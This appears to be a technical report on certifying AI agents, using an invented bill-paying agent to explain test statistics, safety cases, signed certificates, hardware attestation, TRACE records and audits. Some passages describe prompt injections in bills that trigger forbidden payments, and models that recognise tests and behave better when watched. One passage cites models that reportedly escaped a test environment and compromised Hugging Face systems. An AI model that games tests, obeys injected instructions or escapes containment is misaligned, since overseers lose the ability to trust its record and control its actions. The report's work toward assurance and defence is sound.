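The design of the pilot made high coverage difficult. Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30% of the rules from the structured method's prompts to avoid testing the rule set against itself. At two scenarios per requirement, 30 scenarios can cover only 15 of the 25 requirements, or 60%, unless some scenarios test several requirements at once. Larger sets of scenarios might do much better, but Tuan and Sanyal didn't try them.

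One of the two authors wrote both the rule set and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The unfavourable results are therefore more convincing than the favourable ones. Whatever method an issuer uses, the certificate should list the requirements that no scenario tests, so that a bank can ask about them.

### Attackers and changed conditions

The bound of 1% after 300 clean trials holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and the agent and its surroundings stay the same.

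An agent that understands one question about fees will probably understand most rewordings of it, so 300 rewordings are not 300 independent trials, and they reveal nothing about how the agent handles other questions. Similarly, running 30 scenarios ten times each measures how consistently the agent handles those 30 situations but covers no new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate the difficulty of each test item.

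A claim that covers several conditions also needs enough trials in each. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, calls for a few hundred clean runs in each condition where it would claim a chance of damage below 1%. If the bill-paying agent serves customers in English and Spanish, 290 clean chats in English and 10 in Spanish support an upper bound of about 1% for English but 26% for Spanish.

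*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that the test cases a company already has often don't match the situations its system will meet. The company may have collected them from past bugs or written them to show off a new feature. Sampling real requests is better, but it misses future changes, such as a new fee or a wave of customers from a bank that has just closed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and that their main risk is that people will read them as unconditional promises of safety.

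Attackers deliberately break the assumptions by searching for inputs on which the agent fails. If a malicious instruction works in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts will probably find the fault, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts will probably succeed too, and can then reuse or sell whatever worked. An attacker can also wait until the system is certified before interfering, and Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out such an attacker.

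For a claim about attacks, the certificate should describe the effort testers put into breaking the agent instead of giving a real-world failure rate. An entry might read, "Three experienced testers with full knowledge of the agent's instructions spent 80 hours on it and found two ways to trigger a forbidden payment, both since closed." A bank can then compare those 80 hours with the effort a criminal might make for the sums involved.

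Researchers have found that language models can sometimes recognise a test and that their behaviour can change when they do. An agent that notices a customer called "Test User 7" and a balance of exactly $10,000.00 might follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real account. Its clean record would then overstate its safety, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

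Testers can reduce this problem by using realistic names, balances and message histories, and by running the agent in shadow mode on real requests. After launch, the deployer can compare the failure rates in live use and in the tests. A large difference may have a harmless cause, such as a different mix of requests, but it means the test result no longer describes the deployment. Limits that software enforces are much less vulnerable, because the payment system blocks the same transfers whether or not the model treats a request as a test.

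### Tests that a model judges

A person can read 300 chats about fees, but hardly 30,000, so testers often use a second model to judge the results. The judge can miss violations or wrongly flag good runs. If it misses one violation in five, 300 runs without a reported violation support an upper bound on the violation rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. If it misses half, the bound is 2%. False alarms mainly add work, because someone has to check each one. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good runs will produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000 runs.

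These corrections work only if the judge misses violations at random. A judge with no information about a fee for foreign transfers will miss every mistake about that fee. It may also share blind spots with the agent if both run on the same model. In the Trust Certificate pilot, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and judged the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that a model may favour its own output, and that having other models write the scenarios does not remove this problem, because the judge stayed the same.

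Research has found that model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on the quality of open-ended answers. A judge that disagrees with people in up to one case in five can't measure a failure rate of 1%. Judges probably do better on narrow questions, such as whether a stated fee matches a table, which is another reason to write narrow claims.

*Best Practice* (2026) advises testers to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample and to check the automated judge for bias. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. It covers tests of models and leaves most questions about agents to other documents, but its advice on automated scoring applies to both.

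A representative sample is not enough for rare violations, however. If the agent misstates a fee in one chat out of 200, a random sample of 100 chats has a 61% chance of containing no misstatement, in which case it can't show whether the judge would catch one. The tester should also give the judge chats with deliberate mistakes. If the judge catches 100 out of 100, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share it misses, at least for the kinds of mistakes the tester thought of.

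When an ordinary program can check the outcome, it is better to use one than a judge. For example, the tester can read the ledger to find out whether the agent sent a forbidden payment.

### One pass rate or several thresholds

Even when tests are judged accurately, a single pass rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the bill-paying agent handles all 170 routine payments correctly but obeys 10 of 30 malicious instructions hidden in bills. It has passed 190 of 200 tests, or 95%, and qualifies for approval under the Trust Certificate's rule, although it obeys a third of the malicious instructions. The deployer could raise the pass rate to 96.7% by adding 100 more routine payments that the agent handles correctly.

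Saparning's proposed AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) avoids this by giving a deployment five scores from 0 to 100, each with its own threshold. The scores cover risk, alignment (whether the system follows human goals, professional norms and regulations), externality (effects on third parties), control (whether people can override the system or shut it down) and auditability (whether logs and records are complete). By default, a high-risk deployment must pass all five thresholds, so a high auditability score can't make up for a low control score. If human safety or critical infrastructure is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold. Under that rule, 29 passes in 30 would not be enough for a threshold of 95.

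As printed, the rule has a mistake. It approves a deployment if the lowest of the five scores reaches the threshold, which works only if a higher score is always better. But Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on third parties, so for these two a higher score is worse. With invented scores and a threshold of 70 for everything, the printed rule gives these results:

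| Deployment | Risk | Alignment | Externality | Control | Auditability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10 | 90 | 10 | 85 | 80 | Denied |
| High risk | 90 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 80 | Approved |

Subtracting the risk and externality scores from 100 before comparing them fixes the problem. The low-risk deployment then scores 90 on both and passes, and the high-risk one scores 10 and fails. Saparning presumably intended this, but software that implements the printed formula would approve the wrong agents.

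Saparning requires test suites and verifiable evidence but gives no formula for turning them into scores. An assessor can count how often the off switch works, but externality includes discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical effects, which two careful assessors could easily score 30 points apart. A confidence interval around such a score would make it look more precise than it is.

Requiring several passes also increases the number of good agents that fail. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. More trials per test would reduce this problem but make testing more expensive.

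ADAS is still untried, so it has no results to compare with those of the Trust Certificate pilot. But the main idea doesn't depend on the five scores. An issuer can set a separate threshold for each claim, such as no oversized transfers, at most 1% wrong fees and at most 5% needless refusals, and show every result in the certificate.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains how separate results together show that a deployment is safe. Without one, a relying party has to work out for itself whether they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars, medical systems and other safety-critical products have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their policies for advanced AI.

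Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which tests whether language models can review such trees, describes the main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution refers to a piece of evidence. Engineers can also attach context, assumptions (statements accepted without support) and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy that still needs an argument.

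The tree can also be a file. This one is for the bill-paying agent's limit on payments to one payee:

```json
[
  {"id": "G1", "type": "goal",
   "text": "The agent cannot send one payee more than 1,000 USD in 24 hours without a person's approval",
   "supported_by": ["S1"], "context": ["C1"]},
  {"id": "C1", "type": "context",
   "text": "The version named in the certificate"},
  {"id": "S1", "type": "strategy",
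   "text": "Argument over every route by which the agent could send money",
   "supported_by": ["G2", "G3"], "assumes": ["A1"]},
  {"id": "G2", "type": "goal",
   "text": "The payment system holds any transfer that would exceed the limit",
   "supported_by": ["Sn1"]},
  {"id": "G3", "type": "goal",
   "text": "The agent has no other way to send money",
   "supported_by": []},
  {"id": "A1", "type": "assumption",
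   "text": "Two payee records never lead to the same person"},
  {"id": "Sn1", "type": "solution",
   "text": "Report on 3,000 oversized transfers sent to a test copy"}
]
```

A program can detect that G3 has no support and that the argument for G1 is therefore incomplete. If the company withdrew the test report, the program could also detect that G2 and G1 had lost their support. It can't assess whether the argument is sound, so a person has to notice that A1 is doubtful, since a fraudster can easily open two accounts.

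This file uses an invented format. The Object Management Group, an industry body, publishes a standard called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). It defines a common data model for claims, arguments and evidence, so that different tools can exchange the same safety case. A certificate could contain a hash of a SACM file and leave the details in that file.

An explicit argument can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a bank wants to know that at most 1 in 10,000 malicious instructions leads to a payment. Testing the whole system would take 30,000 trials without a failure. But if 300 trials without a failure show that the agent obeys at most 1% of such instructions, and another 300 show that a separate check misses at most 1% of the resulting payments, multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 trials.

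The saving depends on the two safeguards failing independently. If the check is another language model that reads the same bill, an instruction that fools the agent may well fool the check too. A check that only compares the payee with a fixed list is much more likely to be independent. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence that both hold is lower, though still at least 90%. Writing the argument down lets a bank challenge the independence assumption.

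Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument for not explaining how its evidence supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". An AI system's failures on hacking tests support such a claim only if the tests were hard and varied enough to reveal the ability, and the argument's author has to argue that they were.

They also object that most safety cases for advanced AI start from the finished system and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. For an agent, the equivalent evidence would include the decision to give it a read-only key or to keep it away from the production database. A company that writes its safety argument after deciding to launch has a strong incentive to conclude that the agent is safe. Safety engineers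 call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made.

Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher whom Barrett and colleagues cite, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A one-sided case could well do that. *Assurance 2.0*, the method Barrett and colleagues use, tries to counter this by requiring reasons to doubt the argument alongside the case for it, and an estimate of the remaining risk. A certificate could include the strongest unanswered objection to each major claim. Few deployers would volunteer one, so the schema or the issuer would have to require it.

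### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case for an aircraft stays in use until the aircraft leaves service, but an agent may need a new safety argument within weeks. Researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, in which software revises the argument using data from live use.

One method starts from a probability for each claim and revises it as successes and failures come in. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes another, which separates disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. For example, a bank may lack confidence in its agent's honesty because it has seen only thirty chats, all without failures, or because it has seen a few thousand with some failures. The first case calls for more tests and the second for a repair.

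The deployer has to attach a live measurement to each claim. For the claim about fees, software could compare every fee the agent states with the fee table. If it found 25 wrong fees in the first 1,000 live chats, the failure rate would be 2.5%, and the certificate's bound of 1% would no longer be credible. Before launch, the deployer should choose the failure rate at which a claim is suspended, so that a bad result can't influence the choice.

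Updating arguments is much harder than updating numbers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which offers reusable templates, lists the obstacles: too much live data to check, the difficulty of automatically revising an argument when an agent's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools. If the bill-paying agent gained a tool for issuing refunds, G3 would become false, but counting failures would not show this, so someone would have to know that a refund is another way to send money.

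A deployer can start with a simpler system in which software suspends any claim whose live measurements cross the chosen level, and a named person reviews the argument after every change to the agent's tools or permissions. The current status of each claim must be kept in a separate file, because any edit to a signed certificate invalidates its signature.

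## Signing the certificate and proving that the certified agent is the one running

A relying party needs the signed certificate and the separate file that gives the certificate's current status. It also needs evidence, which the signature can't provide, that the agent asking for access is the one the certificate describes.

### Issue, publication, checking and withdrawal

Two JSON files can contain the same fields in a different order, or with different spacing, and their hashes will then differ. Before signing, the issuer has to put the file into a fixed form. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, gives a procedure for signing log records that works equally well for certificates:

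1. The issuer writes the complete file without a signature field.
2. Software converts it to a canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields and the spacing.
3. The software hashes the result and signs the hash with the issuer's secret key.
4. It adds the signature to the file as a new field.

To check the certificate, a relying party removes the signature field, repeats the conversion and the hash, and uses the issuer's public key to verify the signature. The party must get that key from somewhere other than the certificate, such as a contract or the issuer's website. Otherwise an impostor could write a false certificate, sign it with a new key and include the matching public key in the file.

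The issuer then publishes the certificate at a fixed address or in a registry. Hosting it at a fixed address costs almost nothing, and the agent's A2A card can link to it. A registry makes certificates from many issuers easy to find, but someone has to run it and decide who may add entries.

When the fictional bill-paying agent asks a bank for access, the bank's software fetches the certificate and checks its schema, signature and dates. It also checks that the bank accepts this issuer, that the certificate covers the requested action, and that the issuer hasn't withdrawn it. Suppose live monitoring has found too many wrong fees. The status file might then look like this:

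```json
{
  "certificate_id": "example-0147",
  "status": "partly suspended",
  "claims": {"C1": "valid", "C2": "suspended"},
  "reason": "25 wrong fees in the first 1,000 live chats",
  "issued": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
  "next_update": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "signature": "MEQCIB..."
}
```

The status file needs its own date and signature. Without them, an attacker who controls the bank's connection could keep supplying an old file that lists every claim as valid. A bank that checks the file only once a day may accept a withdrawn certificate for up to 24 hours.

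The bank also has to decide what to do when the status file is missing or out of date. Refusing all requests is safest, but a fault on the issuer's server would then stop customers from paying their bills. The bank could let the agent keep reading bills and refuse only transfers.

### Signed JSON, Verifiable Credentials and public logs

Plain signed JSON is the easiest format to produce, and a risk officer can read it without special software. Its main disadvantage is that each issuer invents its own fields for dates, status and signature, so a bank with 20 partners may need 20 slightly different programs to check their certificates.

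Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), standardize these common fields. The limits, claims and evidence go into the part of the credential that describes its subject. Software built to check digital diplomas or licences can then check the signature and dates, but it can't interpret a transfer limit unless the issuer and the relying party also share a schema for certificates. Some of the signature methods let the holder reveal part of a credential, such as the spending limits, and keep the list of tools private. The format is more complicated, though, and because it allows several signature methods, the issuer and the relying party have to support the same one.

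With either format, an issuer can give different certificates to different readers or quietly delete an embarrassing one. A public append-only log makes this much harder. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for such logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. The design generalises Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that browsers use to check websites. A website's owner can search those logs for certificates that someone else obtained in its name.

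The issuer sends its signed certificate to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and whether the certificate meets any entry conditions it has published, then adds the certificate to the log and returns a receipt containing a compact proof that the entry is there. In the usual design, the service arranges the hashes of all entries in a tree, where each higher hash is calculated from the two below it, and signs the top hash. The proof consists of the other hashes needed to calculate the top hash from a single entry. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the proof for a log with 8 entries needs three hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log with a million entries needs about 20.

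The bank can check a receipt offline if it has the service's public key. But the service doesn't test the agent, so a false certificate can have a genuine receipt. Birkholz and colleagues accept that the log can't prevent dishonesty and aim to hold issuers accountable for what they sign. They recommend that an issuer register a new statement when it learns that a product's quality has changed, but they leave it to others to decide how relying parties find out. An offline check won't show a later withdrawal, so the bank still has to look for newer entries.

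A log can be combined with the other formats, because an entry may contain any kind of file, or only its hash if the contents are confidential. The issuer must still sign the entry in COSE, a binary format. Signed JSON is enough for a retailer if only one payment processor relies on its refund agent's certificate. Verifiable Credentials make sense where relying parties already use them. A log is most useful when an independent issuer has many relying parties, because the issuer may be tempted to hide how many certificates it has had to withdraw. Tools for SCITT may take a while to settle, because *SCRAPI* (2026), the web interface for registering statements and fetching receipts, was still a draft in May.

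### What the signature leaves open

A valid certificate is a public file, so anyone can copy it and present it to the bank. To stop this, the issuer can include the agent's own public key in the certificate. The bank sends the agent a random number, the agent signs it with the matching secret key, and the bank checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.

This shows that the caller has the right key, but not which software is using it. The payments company could switch to a cheaper model, raise a limit for one large customer, or forget to install an update, and the agent would still answer the bank's challenge correctly. The company can send hashes of the running files to the bank, but it computes them on its own machines, so a bank that doubts the company's honesty or competence has little reason to believe them.

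### Hardware attestation step by step

Hardware attestation moves part of this trust from the company to the maker of its processor. The usual terms for the parties come from an IETF document on remote attestation known as RATS. The attester is the machine that runs the agent, the verifier checks the machine's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. For the bill-paying agent, the process could run as follows:

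1. The company's server starts the agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor shields from the server's operator. The processor hashes the software it loads there. This hash is the measurement.
2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys, and the secret key never leaves the TEE.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
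4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the new public key. The key that signs the report traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
6. The verifier signs its result. The bank reads it and decides whether to let the agent in.

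The random number prevents the company from replaying last month's report. The public key prevents the company from running the certified agent on one server to produce good reports while another server deals with the bank. The bank can also verify the reports itself, although few banks will want to maintain a list of processor certificates.

Step 5 requires an expected value, which should come from the certificate. The issuer measures the version it tested and adds the result to the other hashes:

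```json
"expected_measurement": {
  "platform": "amd-sev-snp",
  "value": "sha384:c9e4...77b0"
}
```

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a draft from Huawei, extends the chain to the model. The hardware measures the TEE, the TEE measures the agent's code and configuration, and the agent's software checks the model's signature before loading it. At each level, a component the verifier already trusts reports on the next one, so the agent never attests to its own integrity. If one component fails the check, the verifier has to reject the whole agent, unless the bank's policy allows failures in models that aren't critical.

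This works only for a company that runs its own model, because the company's processor can't measure what happens on another company's servers. For a rented model, Messous suggests naming the model in the report so that the verifier can look for an endorsement from its provider. The evidence for the model is then only as reliable as that endorsement, even though the rest of the report comes from hardware.

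Another weakness is that the measurement covers the software only as it was when the processor loaded it. An agent that later fetches new instructions from a database still has the same measurement. The company should put the instructions and permission settings inside the measured software, or have that software check their hashes before using them.

The hardware can also fail, because TEEs protect poorly against an attacker who can open the server, and here the attacker may be the company that owns it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from protected machines using equipment costing less than $1,000. With a stolen attestation key, a company could sign a report for software it isn't running. A bank can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to run at a large cloud provider, whose staff have no obvious reason to help the payments company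 cheat.

### TRACE

The most developed format for combining this evidence into one file is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE, a company that sells software for TEEs, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They introduced it in June 2026, and in August the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of TRACE.

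A TRACE file is called a Trust Record. *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

| Field | Contents | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile`, `iat`, `cnf` | Version of the format, time of issue, public key | EAT, a format for attestation claims |
| `subject` | Identity of the running agent | SPIFFE |
| `model` | Provider, name, version and hash of the model | SPDX or CycloneDX |
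| `runtime` | Type of processor, measurement, source of reference data | RATS |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and the mode ("enforce") | None |
| `data_class` | Sensitivity of the data ("confidential") | None |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the record of tool calls, and their number (3) | MCP, A2A |
| `build_provenance` | How the software was built, and from which source | SLSA |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's result ("affirming") | EAR |
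| `transparency` | Address of the entry in a public log | SCITT |

A bank could check the Trust Record against a certificate by comparing the measurement, the model and the hash of the rules in each. If they match, the certificate's test results apply to the agent that produced the record. The sample record contains no test results, human approvals or expiry date, so it can't replace a certificate.

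The sample also shows why the bank's software should compare fields with each other. The time of issue, written as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the address of the log entry contains the date 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the sample, but a program that checked only the format of each field would accept it, and a one-year gap between those dates in a real record would need an explanation.

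The model entry is more of a problem because it gives a hash for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic runs on its own or its partners' servers and doesn't release. A company that rents the model would have to get the hash from Anthropic and have some reason to believe that Anthropic had used those weights for the company's requests.

At launch, TRACE was a "developer preview" whose format might change before version 1.0. It supported Intel's and AMD's protected environments and Nvidia's H100 chip, and OPAQUE's own platform on request. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies use it. The hosting arrangement is also less settled than the announcement suggested. The Linux Foundation originally wrote that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group,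 would host the technical work. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

A Trust Record can remain in use after the cryptography that protects it is no longer secure. The TII (2026) announcement lists post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, among the institute's contributions. The sample record uses an ordinary type of key that a large quantum computer could break, so a bank that must keep records for many years should ask which kind of cryptography its supplier uses.

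OPAQUE (2026) promotes TRACE as a way to prove what AI agents "actually did". To show the need for it, OPAQUE cites OpenAI models that got out of a restricted test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. It correctly argues that written policies don't prove which controls were in force. A Trust Record could have shown which policy applied where the models ran, but not everything they did on Hugging Face's servers.

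According to *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026), a record can show that a given workload ran under given conditions, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. According to the project's documentation, TRACE also doesn't record the model's reasoning or protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or power use. Suppose the bill-paying agent accepts a false invoice and sends $900 to a thief. The bank would still receive a valid Trust Record, because the certified software was running, the payment was under the limit, and every hash matched.

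### Records of what the agent did

The tool transcript in a Trust Record is only a hash and a count, so the bank needs the log itself to find out what the three calls did. The agent's own account isn't enough. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a test agent that is meant to report only the weather. When asked about something else, it politely refuses, but the log shows that it called tools it had never declared.

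Three proposals for agent logs have been submitted to the IETF, partly in response to legal requirements to keep logs. All are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no formal status as standards. Their first versions expired between August and October 2026.

| Draft | What goes into the log | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* | The whole session, including messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning | Not fixed; the signed record can go into a SCITT log |
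| Sharif | One JSON record per event, with 11 mandatory fields | Usually the deployer |
| Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* | One record for each action with real consequences, such as a payment or a credit decision | An independent custodian |

The full session is the most useful record after an accident, because an investigator can see the message that misled the agent. It also contains the most personal data. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that the visible reasoning may differ from the process that produced the action, so an investigator shouldn't treat it as proof of why the agent acted.

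Sharif links the records in a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N − 1)

If someone changes the amount in record 40, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 41. But a deployer that controls the whole log can change record 40 and recalculate every later hash. Signatures don't necessarily prevent this, because they are optional in Sharif's format and use the agent's key, which the deployer may also control.

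Emirdag proposes sending each record, as the agent acts, to a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent. The custodian checks that the record continues the chain and has the next sequence number, then issues a receipt. The deployer then can't rewrite old records without the custodian's help. However, this slows down recording, because the deployer can't finish one record until it has finished the previous one. An agent that makes hundreds of payments at once would have to queue them or keep several chains.

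Sharif and Emirdag both protect privacy by logging hashes of inputs and outputs. This can make the log useless for checking limits. Software can't tell from the hash of a transfer request whether the amount was above $1,000, so the deployer has to keep the actual amounts and give auditors access to them. Hashing may also provide little privacy. There are only 100,000 possible amounts from one cent to $1,000, so anyone who knows the rest of a request can hash every possibility and find the one that matches.

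An unaltered log can also be incomplete. Khare, who develops a logging tool for agents, points out that a recorder captures only the events that reach it. A program that watches MCP traffic, for example, records only the requests that pass through it. If the bill-paying agent has another route to the payment system, its transfers by that route go unrecorded and leave no gap in the sequence numbers. The best check is to compare the agent's log with one the agent can't influence. The bank should match every transfer in its ledger with a record from the agent, and investigate any that has none.

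### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Attestation and logs concern the agent in use, but a relying party may also doubt the tests. A developer may not want to give its model to an outside tester, and the tester may not want to reveal the questions in case the developer trains the model to pass them.

An attestable audit runs the tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer and the tester first inspect the program that will run. Each checks the TEE's measurement, and then the developer sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted. The program runs the model on the questions, and the TEE produces a signed report with the score and hashes of the model, the questions and the program. Neither side sees the other's material, and a bank can check the report later. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a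 prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

An audit can run inside a TEE with little slowdown. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that Nvidia's protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. But the audit has the same weaknesses as other hardware attestation. For an agent, the tester must also either put simulated tools inside the TEE or accept results that depend on systems outside it.

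A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the secret values used in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof that a model matching the commitment gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or having to trust a processor.

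These proofs take far more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving the 300 fee chats from the bill-paying agent's certificate would take up to 75 hours with one proof per chat, and 30,000 chats would take up to most of a year on one machine. Newer methods may be faster, but an agent often calls its model many times in one task, which adds to the proving time. The proof also doesn't cover the behaviour of the agent's tools.

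With either method, the bank has to check that the model in the report is the one now in use by comparing the hash or the commitment with evidence from the live system. A deployer that rents its model can't supply this evidence alone. It needs a provider willing to run the audit, publish the result and attest to which model handles each request.

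## Using the certificate in an audit

A bank that doesn't want to test a payments company's agent itself, and doesn't trust the company's own tests, can ask for an audit. An independent auditor examines the evidence and signs an audit opinion on whether the company met stated criteria. Companies that sell AI agents already offer buyers the results of three kinds of audit: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. A company can do well in the first two without anyone testing its agent.

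### What the existing audits cover

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Result | What the bank still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Design of a service provider's controls on one date | Accountant's opinion | Did the controls work afterwards? |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether the controls worked over a period | Accountant's opinion | Do these controls limit what the agent can do? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Certificate | Do this agent's safeguards work? |
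| AIUC-1 | An agent that its vendor selects | Certificate | Is this the version, with the tools, that will have access to the accounts? |

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki explains that an examination can cover any combination of five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only a licensed accountant may sign the report, and it provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 isn't a certification, because two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things examined. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report covers whether they operated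 effectively over a period.

If the payments company's SOC 2 report covers only security, the auditor may find that the company protects passwords and customer records well and never look at the $1,000 transfer limit. The company could bring the limit into scope by promising it to customers, since the accounting firm KPMG lists a provider's service commitments among the points where AI can become relevant to a SOC 2 examination. If the report also covers processing integrity, the auditor has good reason to test the transfer block as a control. The certificate would give the auditor the exact wording of the limit and the name of the system that enforces it.

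ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for setting up, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI (Aprio, 2026). Outside bodies can accredit certifiers, as the American board ANAB has done for Aprio, an accounting firm that certifies organisations against the standard. But Sensiba, another accounting firm, points out that the standard doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't.

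Certificates are useful in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as evidence of whether the company follows its own procedures. If those procedures require a full retest after every model upgrade, the auditor can pick three past upgrades and look for a new certificate after each one.

### An auditor's use of the file, step by step

An audit of the certificate itself would answer the bank's question more directly. Software can do much of the work:

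| Step | Software can | The auditor has to |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | List the versions, tools and limits in each certificate | Decide whether the criteria are suitable |
| Match the live system | Recompute hashes and compare settings | Make sure the files come from the system that customers use |
| Test the design | Find gaps between rules and claims without evidence | Judge whether each control would prevent the harm |
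| Test the operation | Check every transfer against the numerical limits | Read samples of chats and approvals |
| Rerun tests | Run the scenarios and count failures | Choose new scenarios and explain any differences |
| Report exceptions | List every mismatch | Decide how serious each one is and what opinion to give |

The auditor and the company first agree on the deployment, period and criteria for the audit. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes suitable criteria as relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable. The bill-paying agent's first limit, a maximum of $1,000 per transfer, is easy to measure. "Do not pressure customers to approve a payment" isn't measurable until someone defines pressure, for example as asking again after a customer has said no.

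Completeness is harder to judge, because a company that writes its own certificate also chooses what to leave out. If the certificate doesn't limit the number of payments an agent can make per day, for example, an auditor who checks only the stated limits won't flag an excessive number. The auditor should therefore compare the certificate with the harms that such an agent could cause. General AI frameworks offer only limited help with this. In *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, an interviewee expects auditors to supplement those frameworks, because people tolerate far less error in heart surgery than in holiday bookings.

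An audit might cover six months or a year. Six months of an agent with 90-day certificates includes at least three certificates, and possibly many more versions if the company often changes the agent. The auditor needs all of them, including any that the company withdrew.

To check that the certificate matches the live system, software compares hashes of the running agent's files with those in the certificate. The auditor should choose the time of the check and copy the files directly from the live system. Otherwise the company could supply the right files from a test server. Hardware attestation can make this substitution harder.

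A match on the day of the audit shows only what is running that day. To check what ran earlier, the auditor needs the company's record of every release and should compare each release with the certificate in force at the time. If a release on 3 January matches no certificate, the agent ran without one until the next matching release.

**Design.** The auditor then asks whether each control would achieve its purpose if it worked as described. Suppose the transfer block compares the amount with 1,000 and ignores the currency. It would work for dollars but let through a payment of £1,000, which is worth more than $1,000. Testing only with dollar payments would not reveal this. A program can flag a missing currency field, but a person has to realise that customers may have bills from abroad.

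**Operation.** Software can compare every transfer in the bank's ledger with the $1,000 limit and add up the payments to each payee over every 24-hour period, so the auditor doesn't need a sample to check numerical limits.

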